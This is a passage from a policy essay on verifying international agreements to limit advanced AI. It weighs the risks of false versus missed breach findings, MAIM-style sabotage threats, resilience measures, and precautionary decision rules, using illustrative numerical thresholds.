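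The problem is less severe for facts that a rival can already discover. Large data centers and their power supplies are visible, so a state gives away fairly little by declaring their locations. The data centers' contents and weak points are more sensitive. The parties could therefore agree, before any dispute, on a short list of measurements that would resolve a suspicion and on who may see them. Agreeing on this would be much harder once one side had accused the other.

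### Making an attack less useful

Access may fail to clear the accused, so it would also help if neither side had much to gain from an attack. Frelinger and Mueller take this approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, which borrows from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they changed. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to leave leaders with more options, not to win the race or slow it down.

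Mazarr has a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects pre-emptively. He accepts that promises are not enough when the two trust each other so little, so each would also collect better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and protect its data centers by dispersing them, strengthening them and building spare capacity.

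Resilience can weaken the spiral of mutual pre-emption by raising how likely a rival's attack must seem before a government prefers to attack first. In the earlier example, a government lost 100 if its rival attacked first and 40 if it attacked first itself, so it preferred to attack once it put the chance of a rival attack above 40%. If better protection reduced its loss from being attacked to 60, it would wait until the chance was above 67%. If its rival's computing and cyber units were also more likely to survive and retaliate, it might lose 50 instead of 40 by attacking first, and the threshold would rise to 83%. If a false accusation led the government to put the chance of attack at 50%, it would attack in the original example but not in either of the others.

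But some of the protective measures conflict with the agreement. Mazarr's list includes hiding parts of a country's AI infrastructure, which is also what a violator would do. An inspector who found an undeclared cluster could not tell whether its owner feared an attack or was training a forbidden model. Parties would do better to rely on measures they can declare, such as spare power supplies, backup copies and replacement parts. They could also disperse their chips, as long as the secretariat had a full list of the sites.

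Protection can also look threatening. The superpowers limited missile defenses in the ABM Treaty partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. If the United States protected its data centers while Chinese ones remained exposed, Beijing might suspect that Washington was preparing to attack. Protecting data centers should cause less alarm than building missile defenses, because it does not stop missiles aimed at other targets. Measures to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces would be harder to distinguish from preparations for an attack. The two sides could reduce this danger by becoming more resilient at roughly the same pace.

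Making a project resilient to mistaken sabotage also makes it resilient to justified sabotage. Enforcement by force then becomes less effective, so states have to rely more on inspections and on penalties such as sanctions or suspending the agreement.

### The stabilizing measures proposed with MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep a system of threatened sabotage from escalating. One is to make the escalation ladder explicit, so that states know which responses to expect and do not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. Another is to build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also recommend more transparency about AI projects, including inspections by AI systems that could report on compliance without revealing secrets.

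A declared escalation ladder could reduce the damage from a false finding. If Beijing knew that Washington would interfere with a training run before considering anything worse, it might respond to the interference less drastically. But the proposed ladder runs from espionage to sabotage without requiring the accuser to ask for an explanation. States could add that step and require the accuser to wait a fixed number of days for an answer. Without this step, the ladder limits the severity of the accuser's first response but does little to help the accuser discover that it is wrong. The ladder might also make a false finding harder to abandon, because a government that has announced its next step will look weak if it does not take it.

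Putting data centers in remote areas would save lives in a strike, but it would not protect customers elsewhere who depend on them, such as the banks that the Iranian attacks in the Gulf disrupted. Leaders might also find it easier to approve a strike on an isolated building than on one in a suburb. A country could reduce both problems by keeping large training clusters separate from ordinary cloud services, which would also help a rival tell them apart. Companies would lose some flexibility, since the same chips can often do both training and cloud work.

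Transparency is probably the most useful of the three measures for preventing mistakes, but it faces the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. MAIM may worsen that problem, because the state asking for access has openly threatened to sabotage what it finds.

Mazarr objects to MAIM as a whole. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. He and his RAND colleagues warned that it could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM's supporters could reply that rivals may be tempted to sabotage each other with or without written rules, and that an escalation ladder and remote data centers would at least limit the harm. That is a good argument for those measures, but a government can adopt most of them without threatening anyone.

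### Does checking give a violator time to finish?

Questions and inspections take time, and a guilty state can keep training while it answers. A government that waits two weeks might not learn that the accusation was correct until the forbidden model is ready. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how long the breach takes to complete.

Suppose an inquiry takes two weeks and begins on the same day as the breach. If the breach takes two months to complete, the inquiry ends about 46 days before the violator finishes. If the breach takes three days, the violator finishes 11 days before the inquiry ends. All durations here are illustrative. A large undeclared training run might take months, while copying a forbidden model to a secret site, or finishing a run that had paused just short of the limit, might take only days.

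In practice, monitors need time to notice a breach, and a response needs time to work. Suppose the alarm comes ten days after the breach begins and any response takes a week to stop it. A government that acts on the alarm stops the breach on day 17, while one that first holds a two-week inquiry stops it on day 31:

| Time the breach needs | Act on the alarm (day 17) | Check first (day 31) |
|---|---|---|
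| 60 days | Stopped with 43 days left | Stopped with 29 days left |
| 20 days | Stopped with 3 days left | Too late by 11 days |
| 3 days | Too late by 14 days | Too late by 28 days |

The inquiry makes the response too late only for breaches that take between 17 and 31 days. If a breach takes longer, the government has time to investigate and still respond. If it takes less time, even the fastest response would come too late, so skipping the inquiry gains nothing and adds the risk of attacking an innocent state. Immediate action can stop a very fast breach, the case its advocates often cite, only if the alarm and the response are also fast.

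A two-week inquiry could defeat enforcement if the breach takes only a few days. Suppose a breach takes three days, monitors raise the alarm on the first, and a cyberattack could stop the project a day later. Immediate action would prevent the breach, while the inquiry would let it succeed. Even if the breach takes two months, waiting would still help the violator, which would get two more weeks of training and might keep some of what it learned.

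Two weeks may also be too short for a proper inquiry. The American government took almost three months to conclude that the Kara Sea event was not a nuclear test. But some mistakes take little time to find, and officials seem to have caught the false report about the Chinese ship while aircraft were on their way. Checking computer records could be quick if the parties had agreed on the procedure beforehand, but no one has tried it between rivals.

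The parties could also agree in advance that a suspected site will shut down, or run only work that inspectors can observe, during the two-week inquiry. A violator would gain no training time at that site, and an innocent owner would lose two weeks of computing, for which the accuser could pay. If 5% of compliant sites set off a false alarm in a given period, the average loss would be 0.7 days per compliant site. That loss seems small compared with the harm from mistaken sabotage, and a shutdown is easy to reverse, like a short suspension in the repeated-game example.

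A shutdown works only at a site that the inspectors know about. A state could also raise alarms just to keep a competitor's chips idle, so the agreement would need to limit how often one party can request a shutdown. Refusing to shut down is some evidence of a breach but doesn't prove one, since a hospital or an army might depend on the same cluster.

Inquiries also need a deadline, or a violator can prolong them, as the Soviet Union did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. That delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished when Moscow admitted the violation. AI projects may leave much less time. If a country's stock of chips tripled every year and the limit on training runs didn't change, a forbidden run that now took 60 days would take 20 days after one year, about a week after two and little more than two days after three. If monitors still needed ten days to notice a breach and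 a response took a week, a two-week inquiry would end soon enough to stop the run for only about the first seven months. After that, inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously or be able to pause a suspected run within hours.

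## Do these costs defeat the case for a low threshold?

False findings can lead to wars and races, and counting those harms raises the threshold of evidence for declaring a breach or acting on one. The case for a low threshold is that a missed breach could be fatal, and if a forbidden training run takes only a few days, a government that waits for proof may get it too late. An argument that counts only the harm of a missed breach, and treats a false finding as merely unfortunate, is *one-sided precaution*.

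### The case for acting on slight evidence

A missed breach could end in human extinction or in one country's permanent dominance over the rest. People can still correct most other mistakes. A state that wrongly imposed sanctions can lift them and pay compensation, and governments can renegotiate an agreement that collapsed. Someone comparing these outcomes could reasonably accept a great many false findings to avoid one missed breach.

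The argument resembles the *precautionary principle* in environmental policy, which people often summarize as "better safe than sorry". Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several stronger versions. Under one, the probability of a very great harm hardly matters as long as the harm is scientifically plausible.

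The philosopher Catriona McKinnon applies similar reasoning to climate change. She concludes that we should take precautions even though nobody can say how probable a catastrophe is. Unnecessary precautions would waste money that could have done good elsewhere, but catastrophic climate change could make survival on Earth very difficult if we had taken none.

People who want to prevent superintelligence start from a comparable fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft discussed earlier, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction. A similar draft treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone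 Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's *Article XII* appeals to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and holds that the threat is so large and fast that states may have to act pre-emptively, even against a state that has not started a forbidden project but "imminently intends" to.

Like the MIRI draft, the article requires "credible evidence", which could mean a strong case. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same website, also commits parties to a dispute-resolution process meant to minimize unnecessary protective actions. Its drafters evidently expect some accusations to be wrong.

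The book's draft does make accusations easier in one respect. Under its *Article II*, parties are to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Someone still has to establish that the developer exceeded the limits, but nobody has to prove the developer's intent. A breach would therefore count legally as a bid for dominance, but if four breaches in five are clerical errors or small overruns, the assumption does not make them more dangerous.

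These proponents therefore do not go as far as arguing for action on slight evidence, although someone who shared their fears might find that argument hard to reject.

### When both errors can be catastrophic

McKinnon's comparison works because unnecessary climate precautions mostly cost money. But a government that bombed a compliant state's data centers to prevent a catastrophe could start a war that would itself be catastrophic.

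In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this kind of objection to precaution in general. He argues that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating an activity and leaving it alone both carry risks. The same difficulty arises under a rule formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which excludes any option with a nonzero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. A government that suspected a secret superintelligence project would then have to rule out both striking and waiting, and probably everything in between.

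Sunstein objects that people guard against the danger in front of them and overlook the dangers their remedy creates, which he calls *system neglect*. He does not object to spending money to guard against small chances of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) extends the criticism of system neglect to homeland security and even war, and recommends balancing costs against benefits instead.

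System neglect describes one-sided precaution well, but critics of low thresholds can make the same mistake in reverse. Sunstein also thinks people worry most about dangers that come readily to mind, and officials can picture a nuclear war far more easily than a training run that goes fatally wrong. But he also finds that unfamiliar risks often alarm people more than larger familiar ones, so we can't predict from psychology alone which error officials will neglect.

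The philosopher Neil Manson makes a similar objection with a different argument. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out his case against the *catastrophe principle*, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason and reward those who follow the evidence. Similarly, striking a suspected data center might prevent extinction, but it might also persuade the owner to build a superintelligence in secret. The catastrophe principle would therefore support both striking and holding back.

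One could require some evidence that the danger is real, but Turner and Hartzell point out that we would then have to say how much. If we require very little, Manson's objection returns, and if we require a lot, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about much else agree that precaution requires a realistic threat. That requirement excludes far-fetched scenarios, but it does not settle this dispute, because serious people consider both a great-power war and an uncontrolled superintelligence realistic.

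Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a version few of them hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the economist Alan Randall argues that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. For example, officials waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe harm. But Randall accepts that a precaution should not increase the overall danger. A request for an inspection would easily meet that condition, but a strike might not.

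### Does a narrower principle help?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a more limited principle based on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious a rule to use for every decision. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99% certain to yield 15.

Gardiner therefore uses maximin only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the outcomes under discussion are realistic, and the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results. The decision-makers must also care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, so that minimum has to be acceptable.

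A suspected AI breach could well meet most of these conditions, but there may be no option with an acceptable worst outcome, because waiting could lead to extinction and a strike could lead to nuclear war. A strike would not rule out extinction either, since it might only delay the project.

When no option is safe, two rules that both sound precautionary can lead to opposite choices. The Encyclopedia uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Under maximin, we would not add the chemical, because the worst outcome would be a dead lake and harmed animals. We would add it under *minimax regret*, which compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

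The same thing can happen with a strike. In this illustration, an AI catastrophe costs 1,000 and a strike costs 210, mostly because of the risk of war:

| | Breach, and a strike would prevent catastrophe | No breach | Breach, and a strike would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | −210 | −210 | −1,210 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst result is then −1,000 instead of −1,210. Minimax regret recommends striking, because striking can leave a government at most 210 worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing can leave it up to 790 worse off than striking. Neither rule uses the probability of a breach, so we can't use either to decide where to set a threshold.

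*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few different practices, like those in navigational systems, match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does. That seems a sensible approach to AI agreements, where possible responses to a suspected breach range from asking a question to launching a missile.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a test for choosing among precautions. The principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. A principle of preventing any realistic catastrophe would recommend striking a suspected data center because of the AI inside, but it would also recommend against the strike because a war might follow. The strike therefore fails the test. An inspection would probably pass, since it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the least costly.

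Randall adds that a precaution should produce evidence, and that we can act on weaker evidence when the action is likely to produce more. Inspectors can find out what a cluster has been doing, but they will learn much less after someone bombs it. So precaution does give some direction, toward early and mild responses.

### A threshold that counts both errors

A government considering force has to weigh the risk of wrongly finding a violation against the risk of missing a real one. AI Frontiers urges states to establish clear thresholds for action but does not propose a figure. A simple rule shows what that figure would depend on.

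Let *p* be the probability of a breach. If the government acts and the accused is guilty, it gains *B* compared with not acting. If the accused is innocent, it loses *F*. Acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

One-sided precaution treats *F* as if it were close to zero. The following values, like the others in this section, are illustrative:

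| Loss from acting wrongly (*F*) | Gain from acting rightly (*B*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 210 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 210 | 150 | 58% |

An *F* of 210 could consist of 10 for physical and diplomatic damage, plus 200 for a 20% chance of a war that costs 1,000. In the earlier four-step chain, the chance that force would lead to retaliation and then catastrophe was 3% with the lower values and 27% with the higher ones. Replacing the 20% with those figures would give thresholds of about 4% and 22%.

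The choice of *F* greatly affects when a government should act. About 15% of the alarms from the illustrative monitoring system were correct. With *F* at 10, a government should act on every alarm. It would even gain slightly by acting against all 10,000 suspected sites without monitoring them, because 1% are in breach. With *F* at 210, one alarm is not enough to justify action, but two independent alarms are, because they raise the probability of a breach to about 77%.

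A *B* of 1,000 is also too high, because it would be right only if every missed breach ended in catastrophe and acting always prevented it. If a missed breach is catastrophic only 30% of the time and acting averts half of those catastrophes, *B* falls to 150. With *F* at 210, the threshold is then 58%, so a government should act only if it thinks a breach is more likely than not.

These figures include the risk of war only when the accused is innocent, but a guilty state might retaliate too. If the government also loses 210 by acting on a correct finding, its gain of 150 still leaves it 60 worse off. Acting would then be a mistake however strong the evidence, so the objection is to the response rather than the finding. Some people who oppose declaring breaches on slight evidence may really oppose bombing any state's data centers, even a guilty state's.

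Nobody can measure *F* or *B*, and a calculation can make a guess look like knowledge. Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for treating real decisions as if they were casino bets with known odds. Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is redundant because we would reach the same decisions by treating outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely and choosing the best expected result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Hansson's point against him. Hansson's warning is a good reason not to write 17% into a treaty, but the rule is still useful for showing what someone must believe to support a given threshold. Anyone who wants a threshold of 1% must think that acting rightly gains about a hundred times as much as acting wrongly loses.

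A government can also apply its caution twice, once in estimating the chance of a breach and again in setting the threshold for action. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. An analyst who took this advice might report a 5% chance of a breach as 15%. If leaders had already lowered their threshold to 10% because missing a breach would be terrible, they would act even though the analyst's real estimate was below that threshold. Analysts should therefore report the probability they believe and leave the caution to whoever sets the threshold.

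### Extinction would be worse than a great war

These examples give an AI catastrophe and a catastrophic war the same cost of 1,000. Someone could object that a war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If extinction has a cost of 100,000, *B* is 15,000 after the same two discounts, and with *F* at 210 the threshold is only about 1.4%.

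This reply shows that a government could reasonably act on evidence far short of proof. But a false finding can also make extinction more likely, by ending an agreement that was holding back dangerous projects or by driving the accused state's AI work into hiding. If extinction matters more than anything else, so do these effects, and they belong in *F*. The cost of extinction then largely cancels out of the calculation, and the decision depends mainly on how much acting changes the probability of extinction.

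In the example, acting rightly lowers that probability by 15 percentage points, which is half of 30%. If acting wrongly raises it by 1 point, the threshold is 1/(1 + 15), or about 6%. If acting wrongly raises it by 5 points, the threshold is 25%. A strike that only causes a delay might lower the probability by much less than 15 points. If such a strike lowers the probability by 3 points when right and raises it by 1 point when wrong, the threshold is again 25%.

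Even people who think no gain could outweigh extinction have to compare the chance of extinction from acting with the chance from waiting, because neither is zero.

The reply is also much weaker if the main fear is a rival's dominance. The people of a dominated country would still be alive, and many of them might prefer that to a nuclear war. Evidence that China has a controllable AI system that would give it an advantage therefore does not justify the low threshold that a risk of extinction might, although advocates of a low threshold can easily mention extinction and domination together.

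### Declaring a breach without striking

A government can declare a breach without attacking anyone. It can also respond to a suspicion before it declares anything. Milder responses have a smaller *F*, so they can have a lower threshold:

| Response | *F* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an inspection | 1 | 60 | 2% |
| Pause the suspected site | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Suspend the agreement | 50 | 75 | 40% |
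| Strike the site | 210 | 150 | 58% |

This is the most successful reply. It shows that slight evidence can be enough for some responses, and that different responses can have different thresholds.

Toxicologists are similarly cautious when they set exposure limits for humans, usually dividing the level that seems acceptable in animal experiments by 100. The margin allows for what they don't know, and the limit isn't a finding that any higher exposure is poisonous. A secretariat could likewise list a site as "unverified" and pause its operations without accusing its owner of breaking the agreement.

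However, a public breach finding is riskier than an inspection request because it could make the accused expect an attack and commit the accuser to a response. Suppose a public finding has the same *F* and *B* as the inspection in the table, except that it adds a 10% chance of a strike, whether or not the accused is guilty. Adding a tenth of the strike's values gives an *F* of 22 and a *B* of 75, which raises the threshold from about 2% to 23%.

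The reply therefore works only if governments can keep a declaration from leading to force. The parties could reserve the word "breach" for findings that meet a high threshold and agree that using force requires a separate decision on stronger evidence. A government that has already threatened to strike after any breach has given up much of this protection.

### Deterring cheats with a low threshold

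A low threshold might deter states from breaking the agreement by convincing them that they would be caught. It could then be worthwhile even if many findings were wrong.

As with sabotage under MAIM, deterrence depends on how much more likely punishment is for a cheat than for a state that complies. A lower threshold usually raises both chances:

| Threshold | Chance of a response if cheating | Chance if complying | Difference |
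|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| High | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Low | 96% | 30% | 66 points |
| Very low | 99% | 80% | 19 points |

With these numbers, a very high threshold deters poorly because most cheating states escape punishment. Lowering it somewhat improves deterrence a great deal. Each further reduction means catching a few more cheating states but punishing many more compliant ones, so deterrence weakens again.

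Deterrence also makes the remaining alarms less reliable. If fear of detection cuts the share of suspected sites in breach from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that an alarm is correct falls from about 15% to 3.5%. As in Green and Porter's model, the parties may still have to respond to deter future breaches. The rule for a single decision leaves out this effect, so deterrence can justify responding at a lower probability than *F* / (*F* + *B*).

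A low threshold does not require a harsh response. In the repeated-game example, a two-round suspension was enough to make cheating unprofitable. A penalty of that size might fail to deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world, since hardly any penalty would outweigh that gain. The other parties would then need to detect the project and physically stop it, and a lower threshold would help only if it led them to the project sooner.

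A threshold also deters only those who know about it. A government that secretly decides to strike at a 5% chance of a breach takes on the full risk of attacking by mistake without deterring anyone. If it announces the policy, compliant states will know that a false alarm could get them attacked, and some may start preparing for an attack.

### Missed breaches destroy agreements too

Agreements can collapse because one side cheats and the other finds out too late. Until it finds out, the honest party holds back while its rival gains ground, and afterwards it may never trust such an agreement again. An account of why agreements collapse is equally one-sided if it blames only false findings or ignores them.

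Correctly finding a breach is not always necessary or sufficient to preserve an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention survived nearly two decades of Soviet violations, while the INF Treaty collapsed after a finding of breach that was probably correct.

Suppose an agreement is worth 100, and its chance of collapse is 60% after a missed breach, 50% after a correct finding and 30% after a false finding. Acting on a real breach then preserves 10 on average, and acting on a false finding loses 30. If *F* was 10 and *B* was 150 before we counted the agreement, counting it raises *F* to 40 and *B* to 160. The threshold rises from about 6% to 20%.

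If correct findings usually led the cheat to give way, and the agreement collapsed after only 10% of them, acting on a real breach would preserve 50 and the threshold would be about 17%. If missed breaches were ignored, it would be 21%. The reply is therefore right that the damage should be counted on both sides, but with these numbers doing so lowers the threshold only a little. The effect would be larger if the agreement were worth much more and an early finding could reliably bring the cheat back into compliance.

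A missed breach can also contribute to a false finding later. The breach that American analysts missed in Iraq in 1990 contributed to the false finding in 2002. A lower threshold might have helped them catch the real program, but it would have made the 2002 mistake even easier to make.
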